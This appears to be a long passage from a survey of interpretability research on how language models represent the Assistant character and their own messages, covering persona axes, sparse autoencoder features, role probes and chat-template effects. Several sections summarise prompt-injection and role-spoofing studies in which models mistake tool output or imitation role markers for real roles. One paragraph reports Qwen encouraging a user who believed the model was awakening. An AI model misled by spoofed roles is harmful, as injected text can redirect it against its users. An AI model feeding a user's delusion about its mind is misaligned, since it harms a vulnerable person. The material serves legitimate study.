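Results from base models are stronger evidence, because a base model has not yet learned to speak as the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained models and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations per opening at each steering strength. Steering toward the Assistant end produced more speakers in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants,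 and fewer with a religious purpose. When the speakers described their character, they more often described themselves as friendly, kind or helpful. Lu and colleagues infer that the axis comes mainly from helpful human characters in the original training text, and that post-training added associations such as being an AI.

They also ran the base version of Gemma on the role-played answers that the post-trained version had written. The first three principal components of the two versions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83, and the default Assistant again lay at one end of the first. The base model had not written these answers, but it represented the kind of character speaking in them in nearly the same way as the post-trained model did. Most of what the axis measures in the post-trained model therefore does not depend on the model having written the text.

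Conversations about the model itself move activations away from the Assistant end of the axis, whereas a measure of self-reference should move them toward it. Lu and colleagues had other models play users in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Activations stayed near the Assistant end during coding and writing tasks, but drifted away when the user pressed the model to reflect on its own processes or describe its experiences. In one conversation, Qwen ended up encouraging a user who believed that the model was awakening, and its activations stayed far from the Assistant end while it talked about its own mind. The axis thus gave its lowest readings when the model was most focused on itself. The model may have lost track of what it is and been playing a mystical AI instead, but then the axis would be measuring which character the model was playing.

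Lu and colleagues write that the axis captures one notion of how a model represents the Assistant, and that a straight line is probably too simple to describe the character.

### The Assistant, assigned personas and characters in stories

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, returned to sparse autoencoder features, this time with comparison conditions. They compared three settings in Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small post-trained model from Google:

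- In the Assistant setting, a user expressed one of 25 emotions about the model, about themselves or about someone else, and the model replied in its default character.
- In the roleplay setting, the model received similar or identical messages, but an instruction told it to be a janitor in a CD store, an English teacher, an assembly robot or a dog named Poppy.
- In the story setting, the user asked for a story that mentioned an everyday object or idea and had a character who expressed one of the same emotions.

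The dataset had 42,500 samples. Danilov and colleagues recorded which features were active on the five tokens between the user's message and the reply, on the word "you" in the user's message, and on the word "I" in the reply. They examined an early, a middle and a late layer, and found about 12,000 to 31,000 active features in each. They discarded features that were active too rarely, were about equally active everywhere, or disappeared when the researchers reworded the instructions.

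They then steered with each remaining feature, adding and subtracting it, on 12 prompts that covered the three settings. A second model compared the resulting 72 outputs per feature with unsteered outputs. They kept a feature only if at least 10 of 12 outputs showed the same effect in at least two of the six combinations of setting and steering direction. A human annotator agreed with the second model on about 92% of a sample of outputs.

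The filters left 529 features across the three layers, and 15 of these made other speakers more like the Assistant. Six added an Assistant trait, such as offering help, five added part of its nature, such as being a language model, and four replaced the speaker with the Assistant. As a control, Danilov and colleagues steered with 50 random directions per layer. Of these 150, 86 also had an effect consistent enough to pass the last filter, so passing it means little. But none of the 86 made a speaker more like the Assistant. If random directions did this as often as the selected features in the same layer, there would be only about a 3% chance of finding none.

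The features for traits and nature were active in an average of 83% of samples in the Assistant setting, 51% in roleplay and 2% in stories. A replication in Llama 3.1 8B found nine such features, with averages of 74%, 56% and 0.03% in the same three settings. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned persona keeps a core of Assistant features, which characters in stories lack.

These averages conceal large differences between features. The next table gives the percentage of samples in which five of Gemma's features were active.

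| Effect of adding the feature | Assistant | Janitor | Teacher | Robot | Dog | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker is an AI or language model | 94.9 | 74.3 | 77.3 | 98.9 | 47.0 | 21.1 |
| Speaker is an AI, joined with personal reference | 73.3 | 13.8 | 42.4 | 38.8 | 16.8 | 0.3 |
| Speaker is Gemma, developed by Google | 86.2 | 11.0 | 22.2 | 67.7 | 28.4 | 0.0 |
| Speaker comforts the user | 99.7 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 | 0.0 |
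| Speaker describes the story or persona instead of performing it | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The feature in the last row shows that labels based on steering alone can be misleading. Adding this feature makes the Assistant appear as a commentator, but the feature was never active when the Assistant spoke for itself. In ordinary use, it probably relates to preparing to write a story.

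### What the story setting rules out

The model writes both stories and ordinary replies after the same role header. A feature that is active in 83% of replies but only 2% of stories therefore cannot be responding just to the header or to the model producing text. First-person grammar is also a poor explanation, at least for features recorded on the word "I", because characters in the stories say "I" too.

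But the stories differed from the replies in other ways. They were about everyday things and most of their characters were not AI assistants, so removing the Assistant also removed AI as a topic and assistants as a kind of character. The feature for comforting the user was active in nearly every reply, even the dog's, but in no story, perhaps only because a request for a story contains no upset user to comfort. Across the three layers, 98 features were characteristic of both the Assistant and roleplay, compared with 12 for the Assistant and stories. Part of the overlap with roleplay could come from the user messages, since many roleplay samples contained exactly the same ones as the Assistant samples.

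Many of the measurements come from the tokens just before the model starts writing. In the story setting, no character has spoken at that point, so a feature could be inactive then and become active later, in a character's lines.

A story in which an AI assistant comforts an upset customer would fill most of these gaps. If a feature were active on the fictional assistant's lines, it would represent assistants in general. If it were inactive there but active when Gemma comforted a real user, the generic assistant concept could not explain it. It would also help to tell Gemma to play another company's assistant, such as Alexa. The closest the study came to this was the assembly robot, which is neither a chatbot nor a language model.

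### The feature that joins AI nature with personal reference

One of the 15 features is closer to self-reference than the rest. Adding it made a speaker present itself as an AI, as other features did. But Danilov and colleagues found that it also carried personal deixis, the use of words such as "I" and "you" whose reference depends on who is speaking to whom. When they subtracted it, the model behaved as if the user were talking about somebody else.

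This is roughly the effect one would expect from reversing a representation of oneself, and clamping the assistant feature in Claude did not produce it. The joined feature's activity also differs from that of a plain AI feature. The feature in the first row of the table was active slightly more often for the robot than for the Assistant, as a generic concept of artificial beings should be. The joined feature was active in 73.3% of the Assistant's replies but only 38.8% of the robot's, although the robot is artificial, says "I" and answers in the same kind of message. It was active slightly more often for the English teacher, at 42.4%, than for the robot.

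Several explanations remain. The feature may represent language models as opposed to factory robots. It may represent the Assistant character and weaken whenever the model plays someone else. Or it may track whom the user is addressing, since users talk to the Assistant about being an AI and to the janitor about records. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure the feature while a user says "I am a language model" and while the model describes a rival chatbot as "it". These tests would show whether the feature responds to the description of a language model or to the model itself.

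The feature for being Gemma has a clearer interpretation. Its content is very specific, since it concerns one named model and its developer. But adding it also affected characters in stories. It made an elven archivist call herself an assistant and describe her library as trained on the knowledge of countless entities. A representation of all the right facts can be applied to any speaker, as Lewis's example of the two gods would predict.

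### A feature that separates speakers without describing them

Danilov and colleagues also looked for a feature that gives the Assistant its manner of speaking, and found none. Instead, the absence of certain other features, which they call Immersive Simulation Mode, set the Assistant's manner apart. These features are active when the model speaks in character, with gestures, scenery and literary language. Subtracting them makes the model sound like an assistant politely reading out a part.

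In Llama 3.1 8B, one such feature was active in none of the Assistant samples and in at least 99.8% of the samples for each persona and for requested stories. A probe using only this feature would separate the Assistant from every other speaker almost perfectly, but it would be detecting immersive fiction rather than self-reference. Any contrast set that compares default replies with role-played ones has this confound, including the one used to derive the Assistant Axis.

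The features also respond to the user's tone. In Gemma, one was active in 23% of the Assistant's replies to users who expressed stress about themselves, although nobody had asked it to play a role. In a small test with 12 emotional conversations, the corresponding feature in Llama was inactive in the first reply but by the fourth had reached the level seen with assigned personas. Danilov and colleagues link this to the drift that Lu and colleagues observed. If they are right, part of that drift is a change in conversational style.

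### The objection that a self-concept has only generic parts

A model's concept of itself might consist of ordinary concepts, such as AI, assistant, helpfulness and Anthropic, that become active together. If so, the search for a separate self feature may rest on a mistake. Similarly, when a nurse from Leeds thinks about herself, she uses the same concept of nursing that she applies to her colleagues and the same concept of Leeds that she applies to the football club. Nobody would expect her brain to hold a second concept of nursing just for herself.

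Each of the three studies gives this view some support. The features that responded to questions about Claude were concepts it had learned from ordinary text. Lu and colleagues describe the Assistant as an amalgamation of many character archetypes. In Gemma, the Assistant's style was closest to the English teacher's, while the features for its traits and nature were strongest in the robot. *Slot Machines* reports that models store the assistant's traits in the same places as everyone else's, which also fits this view.

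If the objection is right, careful controls can mislead. Matching two groups of texts for AI as a topic, the general concept of an assistant, and the Assistant's manner removes every part of the self-concept from the comparison. The difference in activations will then be close to zero, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model does not represent itself.

The joined feature in Gemma is weak evidence against a strict version of the objection. It combines being an AI with personal reference in a single direction, but a sparse autoencoder is trained to use few features at a time, so it may merge two properties that usually occur together even if the network represents them separately.

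### What composition still predicts about "I" and "it"

A better reply is to accept that the parts are generic and ask how the model uses them. Suppose one user writes, "You gave me the wrong price," and another writes, "The assistant in the shop's app gave me the wrong price." Both messages activate concepts of an assistant, an error and a price, but the model should apologise for its own mistake only in the first case. It could not reliably do this if the messages differed only in generic content, so something has to connect the error with the one who is answering. Adding more generic concepts would not help because, as Perry argued, I could have a fuller description of the culprit and still not know whether I am the culprit.

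A list of active features does not show how the concepts are connected. "I told the robot that I was sad" and "The robot told me that it was sad" both involve a first-person speaker, a robot and sadness, but they differ in who is sad. The features listed for Claude could all be active in both sentences, so finding a feature for "I" and a feature for AI active together does not prove that the model represents "I am an AI".

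The composition view therefore makes a prediction that experimenters can test with the eight groups of texts from the worked example. There, the subscripts of each mean stand for topic, person and message, and the part $S$ is present only when all three conditions hold. Add another part, $M$, that is present whenever a first-person text is in an Assistant message, whatever its topic. This is a general marker for the model's own "I", and it can combine with any description. Two shorter sums then measure how much the difference between "I" and a third-person subject depends on who is speaking:

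$$D_{\text{AI}} = \bar{h}_{111} - \bar{h}_{110} - \bar{h}_{101} + \bar{h}_{100} = M + S$$

$$D_{\text{other}} = \bar{h}_{011} - \bar{h}_{010} - \bar{h}_{001} + \bar{h}_{000} = M$$

In $D_{\text{AI}}$, all four groups of texts are about AI, so the generic concepts cancel. In $D_{\text{other}}$, all four are about other subjects, such as nursing.

| What the model has | $D_{\text{AI}}$ | $D_{\text{other}}$ |
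|---|---|---|
| Generic concepts only | 0 | 0 |
| Generic concepts and a general marker for its own "I" | $M$ | $M$ |
| A dedicated representation of itself as an AI, with no general marker | $S$ | 0 |

The alternating sum of all eight means equals $D_{\text{AI}} - D_{\text{other}}$, so $M$ cancels. The sum would therefore be zero for a model that refers to itself by combining a general marker with generic concepts. A zero result is evidence against a dedicated self feature, but the model could still refer to itself without one.

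A large $M$ could still have simpler explanations. A user's "I" usually introduces a need for the reply to meet, while the Assistant's "I" introduces an offer or a disclaimer, and the model may represent this difference in conversational purpose without representing either speaker as itself. If the model works out whose error it was only when it starts to write the apology, the sums would also miss the marker, because it would be absent from the tokens of the sentence under study. Researchers should therefore also measure activations at the start of the reply and check whether changing $M$ there changes which mistakes the model apologises for.

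## The chat template and the assistant role header

To measure a marker for the model's own "I", researchers have to compare similar sentences under the assistant header and the user header. Ordinary chat data doesn't allow this comparison, because style and content almost always change with the header. Messages under the assistant header have the Assistant's polite, well-organised style, and they contain nearly all sentences such as "I am an AI".

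### How the header, the style and AI talk became linked

A probe is trained on chat logs to separate Assistant messages from User messages. If a user writes "whats the best soil for tomatoes" and the reply is a friendly sentence followed by a bulleted list, the probe could use a trace that the header leaves in the activations, or it could use the difference in style. Header and style predict the same label in nearly every message, so a probe that relies on either or both will score about the same on new logs. First-person statements about being an AI are rarer, but they predict the same label when they occur, so the probe will probably use them too.

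*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman et al., 2026) points out that a model could work out who wrote a message from its content or from the structure around it, and that both methods succeed almost perfectly on ordinary conversations, the kind of data the model learned from. A network with two layers could identify the role reliably by finding the most recent special marker and reading the role name after it. But a model doesn't need to learn this method if the content gives the same answer, so its representation of who is speaking may already mix header and style before any researcher trains a probe on it.

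Šekrst traced how AI talk entered this mixture. The first model in the study was Pythia-410M, a small base model trained on the Pile. Šekrst asked it questions such as "Are you conscious?" at 34 points during its training, using five framings that included a plain question and a story about a chatbot. Of 42,500 continuations, only 62 had a speaker who claimed to be an AI, and all 62 were accidental. The model usually answered as a human would, for example as someone discussing meditation.

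The OLMo 2 base model was trained on more recent web text, and 29% of its continuations mentioned an AI in the third person, as in "the chatbot replied". But it wrote as an AI in only 0.8% of cases when the prompt was a plain question.

First-person talk about being an AI is also rare in the training texts. The next table adds counts for other phrases to those already given for "as an AI language model", again per billion tokens. The preference data, used in the second step of post-training, contain pairs of answers with one marked as better.

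| Phrase | Pile | Dolma | Example dialogues | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "as an AI, I" | 0.02 | 0.09 | 6,837 | 2,750 |
| "I am an AI" | 0.25 | 0.69 | 508 | 758 |
| "I don't have feelings" | 2.4 | 2.9 | 175 | 203 |
| "I don't have time" | 226 | 366 | 106 | 165 |

The phrase in the last row, "I don't have time", is less common in the post-training texts than in the other two collections, so the increase in AI phrases isn't part of a general increase in first-person denials. The preference data include rejected answers, so those counts don't show that the developers favoured the phrases.

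OLMo 2 did not pick up the standard disclaimer from its web text, although Šekrst had expected it to because the text included some chatbot transcripts. Šekrst gave the model "As an AI language model, I don't have" and compared the probabilities of six possible next words. Before post-training, "access" had 96% of the probability and "feelings" 0.1%, roughly as expected from how people write about things they lack. After training on the example dialogues, each had about 24%. The model received the sentence as plain text at every stage, so the shift reflects a change in the weights that appears even without the chat template.

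Post-training introduces the assistant header, the Assistant's style and talk about AI together, but they can still occur separately afterwards. Using the chat template, Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 model 25 times to write a diary entry as itself. In 24 of the entries, it described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. These entries have the assistant header and the word "I" but almost no talk about AI, so they are an easy test for a probe that supposedly detects the model's representation of itself as an AI.

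### Role probes trained on the header alone

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built a probe that could learn only from the header. For each model, they took 250 passages of web text and wrapped each passage once in the tags of each of five roles: system, user, assistant, the model's private reasoning, and the output of tools such as a web browser. Since every role had the same passages, the wording could not help predict the role.

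They then recorded the activations of the passage, leaving out the tokens of the tags themselves, and trained a linear classifier at each layer. For a token with activation $h_t$, the classifier gives a probability for each role $r$:

$$P(r \mid h_t)$$

Ye and colleagues call the probability of the assistant role "Assistantness" and the probability of the user role "Userness".

Position in the text was another possible confound. In models that reason before answering, the assistant's answer comes after a block of reasoning, so a probe could identify the assistant role by its distance from the start. Ye and colleagues filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and put matching filler before the tags for the other roles. They accepted a probe only if it was accurate on new web passages and recognised the roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

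They first applied the probe to a conversation between a user and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. They ran the text through the model with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside a single User message. The table gives the average probability that the probe assigned to the role that originally produced each text.

| Original text | Correct tags | No tags | All in one User message |
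|---|---|---|---|
| User's questions | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 82% | 85% |
| Assistant's replies | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The assistant's replies still had 92% Assistantness and only 1% Userness when they were inside the User message. The pattern also held in 200 more conversations and four open models, with everything inside a tool message. The replies' Assistantness fell from 93–100% to 85–98%, and style dominated from the early layers onward. If a "self" probe has learned the same direction, it will fire on a user's message that reads like a chatbot's answer.

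### What high Assistantness does and doesn't show

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models encode style and tags as the same signal. The probe could not have learned what assistants sound like, so its response to style means only that the effects of style and header overlap in the activations. Ye and colleagues add in a footnote that the two are the same only up to overlapping linear projections, so other parts of the activation could still distinguish a real Assistant message from a User message in the same style.

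Probabilities can also hide the effect of the header. In a simplified case with only two roles and invented numbers, suppose that the probe computes a score $z$ and converts it to Assistantness with

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Suppose the assistant header adds 2 to the score, the user header subtracts 2, neutral text adds nothing, and text in the Assistant's style adds 5.

| Text | Under the assistant header | Under the user header |
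|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $z=2$, Assistantness 88% | $z=-2$, Assistantness 12% |
| Assistant-style | $z=7$, Assistantness 99.9% | $z=3$, Assistantness 95% |

The header changes the score by 4 in both rows, but in the second row Assistantness falls by less than five percentage points, which could be mistaken for the model ignoring the header. The real probes could tell the tags apart on neutral web text, so the header does affect the activations. Comparing the scores before converting them to probabilities would show whether this effect persists in Assistant-style text.

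A separate problem is that the replies were in the Assistant's style and were also the tested model's own output. Gpt-oss-20b had written the answers about tomatoes, and for the larger test Ye and colleagues had each model write its own replies. Using replies written by a different model, or by a person imitating the style, would help separate the effect of style from the effect of authorship.

The training passages may also matter, because each contained text in a single role and the probe never had to follow a change of speaker. Edelman and colleagues trained role probes on whole conversations in which every message consisted of random tokens, which have no style. These probes almost perfectly separated ordinary conversations from ones in which models had mistaken tool output for a user's message. Probes closer to the earlier design did worse, and Edelman and colleagues describe them as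 an inconsistent tool for interpretation.

Edelman and colleagues also found that style doesn't outweigh structure in every model. In one test, they put several real messages from different roles into a single message and asked the model whether a snippet came from a tool. In another, they filled messages with random web text, so that content gave no clue, and added imitation role markers written as ordinary text. Gemini 3.6 Flash hardly ever made mistakes because of content but often treated the imitation markers as real. GPT-5.4 made more mistakes because of content. These tests measured answers rather than activations, and Edelman and colleagues caution that a model may use different cues in different contexts. Still, a result about style and header in gpt-oss-20b may not hold for other models.

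The role label can also strongly affect behaviour when the words stay the same. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim, such as $5 \times 16 = 96$, in text presented as the model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other runs they added an exact copy of the claim as a user message, a tool result or a system memory. In ten of twelve combinations of model and task, the most effective of these labels raised the rate of explicit rejection by 23 to 93 percentage points. In the other two, the change was not significant.

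This comparison is less exact than swapping one header for another, because the original condition contained the claim once and the others contained it twice. Chen and colleagues partly checked for this in one model, Qwen2.5-72B, by setting off the copied claim with brackets or a neutral tag that named no role. They attribute part of the increase to this visible boundary and another part to the role label. The label's effect also varied. In Llama 3.3 70B, a user message raised the rate on arithmetic problems from 0% to 60%, but a tool result raised it to only 3%.

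### Turning the template on and off

Researchers can also remove the template altogether instead of moving text between roles. Maczan did this with eight pairs of base and post-trained models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The base models received prompts as plain text, and the post-trained models received them both as plain text and in the chat template. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for example by describing what was happening computationally as it wrote. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and a separate model judged the answers. The table gives the averages for these ten prompts.

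| Measure | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Answers that claim experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |
| Strength of self-reference, from 0 to 2 | 0.72 | 1.27 | 1.90 |

Post-training accounts for 24 of the 41 points between the lowest and highest disclaimer rates, and the template accounts for the other 17. Maczan didn't run the base models with a template, so this division depends on the order of the comparison. We also don't know whether the template has its own effect or only activates something that post-training put into the weights.

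Answers generated without the chat template were often still about being an AI. When asked with the template what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B normally replied that a large language model has no feelings. Without the template, it described "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" and added that people call it AI. The template changed the tone and the claims, but both answers presented the speaker as an AI. A researcher who measured self-reference by disclaimers would have missed the second answer.

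Maczan also compared the average activations at the middle layer. Write $b$ for the average of a base model, $n$ for its post-trained version without the template, and $c$ for the same version with the template. The position of $n$ on the line from $b$ to $c$ is

$$t = \frac{(n-b)\cdot(c-b)}{|c-b|^2}$$

so that 0 is the base model and 1 is the post-trained model with its template. The average position was 0.38, and $n$ lay between the other two in all eight pairs. By disclaimer rate, the models without a template had come 59% of the way, so the two measures don't track the same thing. The averages also came from answers with different words, and Maczan notes that the line captures everything that differs between the conditions. The 38% figure therefore says little about how much of a self-representation depends on the template.

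Steering gives more direct evidence. The disclaimer direction, which Maczan had computed from answers with the template, also worked without it.

| Model | No template | No template, direction added | Template, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 28% | 50% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 53% | 52% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52% | 75% | 75% |

One fixed vector was enough to replace the template's effect on disclaimers. The close match in Llama and Gemma may be partly luck, because the result depends on the steering strength. Maczan chose a strength that had a large effect and produced almost no broken text. At one and a half times that strength, 15% of answers were broken, and at three times, all of them were.

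Qwen's drop under a random direction, described earlier, weakens only half of the steering evidence. The smaller drop after subtracting the disclaimer direction could be a side effect of disturbing the model. But adding the disclaimer direction raised the rate by 30 points with the template on, and a general disturbance like the one from the random direction would have lowered it. Several random directions would make a better control than one, especially without the template, where Maczan reports no random-direction test.

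Maczan's probes averaged 0.82 for disclaimers and 0.81 for claims of experience across the eight models, on the ranking measure described for *AxBench*, where chance is 0.5. But Maczan trained the probes on answers with and without the template, and claims of experience were fifteen times as common without it, so a probe could score above chance just by detecting the template. With equal numbers of answers from the two conditions and the average rates in Maczan's first table, a detector that recognised only whether the template was present would score about 0.74 for claims of experience and 0.59 for disclaimers. These estimates are rough because they treat each answer as a single item, whereas the probes classified tokens. Training and testing the probe within one condition would remove the problem.

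### The reversal from third person to first person

In the earlier comparison, post-training raised Šekrst's ratio of first-person to third-person AI talk about thirtyfold. But the base model had received plain text while the finished assistant had received the chat template, so Šekrst repeated the test with plain text for both.

| Measure | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Post-trained, template |
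|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations with first-person AI talk | 1.8% | 5.2% | 33.8% |
| First-person to third-person ratio | 0.058 | 0.17 | 1.95 |
| "Yes" to plain questions about itself | 30.0% | 32.4% | 8.0% |
| Denials after the prompt says it has no inner life | 53.6% | 48.8% | 92.0% |

When all prompts are plain text, post-training raises the ratio only about threefold. Adding the template raises it another elevenfold, so most of the reversal depends on the format. On the last two measures, the post-trained model without its template scores about the same as the base model. Šekrst concludes that post-training installs a way of answering and that the template determines whether the model uses it.

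Without a template, Maczan's models also disclaimed about three times as often after post-training as before, but adding the template increased the rate much less than it did in OLMo 2. This is possibly because Maczan's prompts asked the models to describe themselves, which may have been enough to make them answer as the Assistant. The models also differ in size and training. OLMo 2 had about a billion parameters in this study, and Pythia had even fewer. Larger assistants go through much more post-training and may keep speaking as the Assistant in plain text, but neither study settles whether they do.

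Plain text is also an unfamiliar input for a chat model, and removing the template changes answers that have nothing to do with the self. In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026), models wrote metaphors about time. With the template, most of them compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, they also chose mirrors, architects, currency and shadows. A direction computed by subtracting activations without the template from activations with it would therefore include whatever makes writing more uniform, along with any change in self-reference.

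The template may also contain information about the model's identity. The standard format for gpt-oss-20b includes a system message whose first sentence identifies the model as ChatGPT. If a researcher removes the whole format, a fall in self-reference could come from losing that sentence rather than from losing the assistant header.

### Controls for a study of self-reference

A test with the template on and off should use the same written answer in both conditions, because otherwise the activations differ partly in what the model wrote. The researcher can then compare the effect on text about the model with the effect on text about, say, a combustion engine:

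$$(\bar{h}_{\text{self, on}} - \bar{h}_{\text{self, off}}) - (\bar{h}_{\text{engine, on}} - \bar{h}_{\text{engine, off}})$$

The subtraction removes any change that the template makes to both kinds of text, such as a general shift towards careful, uniform writing. The remaining difference can still come from AI as a topic, so the researcher also needs text about other AI systems. Any default system message should be present in both conditions or absent from both.

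Putting identical text under different role headers isolates the header's effect better than removing the template does, because the conversation keeps a familiar format. The text can be neutral web passages, or random tokens if the probe has to follow several speakers. But a probe that passes this test on neutral text can still respond to style on real text, as the tomato conversation showed. Researchers therefore also have to test the probe on User messages that are written in the Assistant's style but don't mention being an AI, and on User messages that talk casually about AI.

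The next table shows how detectors for the three properties would respond. Adding style as a property in the crossed design described earlier would increase the number of groups from eight to sixteen.

| Text | Detects the header | Detects Assistant style | Detects first-person AI talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web passage about glaciers, Assistant message | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Bulleted tomato advice, User message | Silent | Fires | Silent |
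| "lol im an ai, ask me anything", User message | Silent | Silent | Fires |
| "yeah im an ai", Assistant message | Fires | Silent | Fires |

A detector of the model's representation of itself as an AI should respond much more strongly to the last text than to the first three, even though the last text doesn't sound like the Assistant. Responding to the tomato advice would suggest that the detector tracks style, while responding to the glacier passage would suggest that it tracks the header.

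The second of these failures is harder to interpret because the model can also use the header to identify its own messages. A trace of the header could be just formatting, or it could be the self-index. Li and colleagues tested this by adding their self-index to a User message. This was enough to make models identify the message as their own, even without the formatting of an Assistant message.

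## The same text in an Assistant, a User and a System message

Li and colleagues tested whether the activations of 25 open chat models from 14 developers distinguish messages in the model's own role from all others, and whether the models can say which messages are their own. Nearly all animals tag the signals they produce themselves. A singing cricket, for example, uses such a tag to suppress its response to its own chirps. But few species recognise themselves in a mirror. Li and colleagues compare the self-index to the tag, and own-message recognition to the mirror test.

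### Neutral texts under three headers

Each test text is a dry description of about 50 to 65 tokens. One begins "Ledger page Qingwu 1 lists three entries" and then describes the lines on the page and its blank back. The researchers put each text into an Assistant message, a User message and a System message, using each model's own chat template, and compared the activations. The role probes of Ye and colleagues use the same idea.

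The words are identical in all three versions, so neither topic nor grammar can explain a difference in activations. The ledger text also has no first or second person, no role name and no instruction. If it contained "I", the model would have to resolve it to a different speaker under each header. An instruction would cause a similar problem, because it calls for a reply when it comes from a user but not when it comes from the assistant.

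The study uses 150 texts, half for choosing directions and half for measurement. The two halves share no wording. The 75 measurement texts come from 15 templates, each filled with five sets of numbers, so they are closer to 15 independent texts than to 75. Li and colleagues account for this by resampling whole templates when they calculate intervals.

In the main experiment, the test message comes first, followed by a User message with a question or a neutral request. Assistants rarely speak first, so the researchers also tried a natural order, in which the user asks for a short description and the test message is the reply.

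### How far the Assistant version stands apart

Let $D_{AU}$ be the distance between the activations of the Assistant and User versions of one text at one layer, and define $D_{AS}$ and $D_{US}$ in the same way, with $S$ for System. The distance ratio for the Assistant version is

$$R_A = \frac{D_{US}}{(D_{AU} + D_{AS})/2}$$

$R_A$ is small when the User and System versions lie close together and the Assistant version lies far from both. For example, if $D_{US} = 2$, $D_{AU} = 4.5$ and $D_{AS} = 5.5$, then $R_A = 2/5 = 0.4$. The ratio is $R_U = 5.5/3.25 \approx 1.69$ for the User version and $R_S = 4.5/3.75 = 1.2$ for the System version. The Assistant version has the smallest ratio, so it differs most from the other two.

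A layer carries the self-index if the Assistant version is the odd one out, by this measure, in at least 80% of the 75 measurement texts. The researchers checked this both on the message itself and at the response onset, the last token before the model starts to answer. A model has a self-index if at least one layer beyond the first third of its depth carries it at either place.

This rule measures how consistently the Assistant message differs from the other two, not by how much. $R_A$ is the smallest ratio exactly when $D_{US}$ is the smallest distance, so distances of 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 would also count if the same order recurred in enough texts. Barring ties, every text also has one role that is the odd one out. If models treated the three roles differently for reasons unrelated to self-reference, the Assistant could still be the odd one out in perhaps a third of them.

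Thirteen of the 25 models have a self-index, and 11 of those have it at every layer in the last third of their depth. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B singles out the Assistant version at all 64 layers and in all 75 texts. Raising the threshold from 80% to 90% leaves the list of models unchanged, and lowering it to 70% adds three.

### Effects on prediction and persistence along the message

A language model predicts the next token at every position, including positions inside a message that it is only reading. Li and colleagues therefore compared its predictions for the same text under different headers. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities $P$ and $Q$ are identical and grows as they differ:

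$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over all possible next tokens $v$. For each model, the researchers divided the divergence between the Assistant version and the nearer of the other two by the divergence between the User and System versions. The median ratio was 0.46 in models without a self-index, 1.3 in models that had an index but did not recognise their own messages, and 5.1 in models that did.

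The distances roughly predict the ratio. For a small difference $\delta$ between two last-layer activations, the divergence is about $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top F \delta$, where the matrix $F$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each direction, so doubling the difference quadruples the divergence. If the predictions are about as sensitive to the self-index as to other directions, the ratio should be near $1/R_A^2$, or 6.25 for the invented distances. Across the 25 models, the predicted and measured ratios ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.94. The measured ratio rose more slowly than the formula predicts, with an exponent of 1.57 instead of 2, though the uncertainty interval includes 2. The agreement shows that the index affects the output, but it is not independent evidence that the index exists, because a model computes its predictions from its last-layer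 activations.

The effect of a header could also fade after a few words. To measure this, Li and colleagues averaged the difference in activations between two versions of a message over the first third of the message and again over the last third, keeping only the part common to differently worded texts. They then divided the length of this common part in the last third by its length in the first. In Qwen3.8-27B, the ratio was 0.99 for the difference between the Assistant version and the others, and 0.50 for the difference between the User and System versions.

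Changing almost anything before a text changes the activations that follow, so for comparison the researchers kept the text in a User message and changed one ordinary word in a sentence before it, for example from "the hospital's record" to "the school's record". In Qwen3.8-27B, the resulting difference kept 0.39 of its length. In models that recognised their own messages, changing a word moved the next-token predictions by a median of 8% as much as changing the header from User to Assistant. In models with no self-index, the median was 81%.

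The same control helps address the concern that any two roles might differ this much. The divergence between the User and System versions was 1.2 to 2.9 times that of an ordinary word, depending on the group of models. Only the Assistant's distance from the other two roles rose with own-message recognition.

A simpler explanation for the difference in predictions might be that the model has had practice writing Assistant messages, with no further sense that they are its own. Post-training typically trains a model only on what the Assistant writes, as G. and Lindsey (2026) point out in *From Simulation to Enaction*. Li and colleagues reply that all the models they compared had learned from templates that mark Assistant messages, yet 12 of them show no special divergence. Training on the format is therefore not a sufficient cause, but some developers' training could be longer or different in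 kind, and the extra practice could produce the index.

### Which models recognise their own messages

To test recognition, the researchers asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" The options were "You (the AI assistant)", the user and the system, in varying order. A model passed if it answered "you" for Assistant messages at least 10 percentage points more often than for either User or System messages.

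Seven models passed the main test. Qwen3.8-27B gave "you" a probability of 0.77 for Assistant messages and at most 0.07 for the others, without any written reasoning. The other six passed only in their reasoning mode, although one of them, MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B, writes no reasoning in that mode. These six identified Assistant messages as their own at rates from 0.97 (gpt-oss-120b) to 0.17 (EXAONE-4.0.1-32B), so a model could pass while failing to identify about five out of six of them.

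All seven have a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the probability that all seven would fall among the 13 models with an index is

$$\binom{13}{7} \Big/ \binom{25}{7} = \frac{1716}{480700} \approx 0.004$$

The calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two versions of gpt-oss and two of Qwen3.8, and each pair presumably shares much of its training. The effective number of cases is therefore smaller and the true probability somewhat higher. The pattern also held in the natural order, where five of 17 models recognised their messages and all five had an index.

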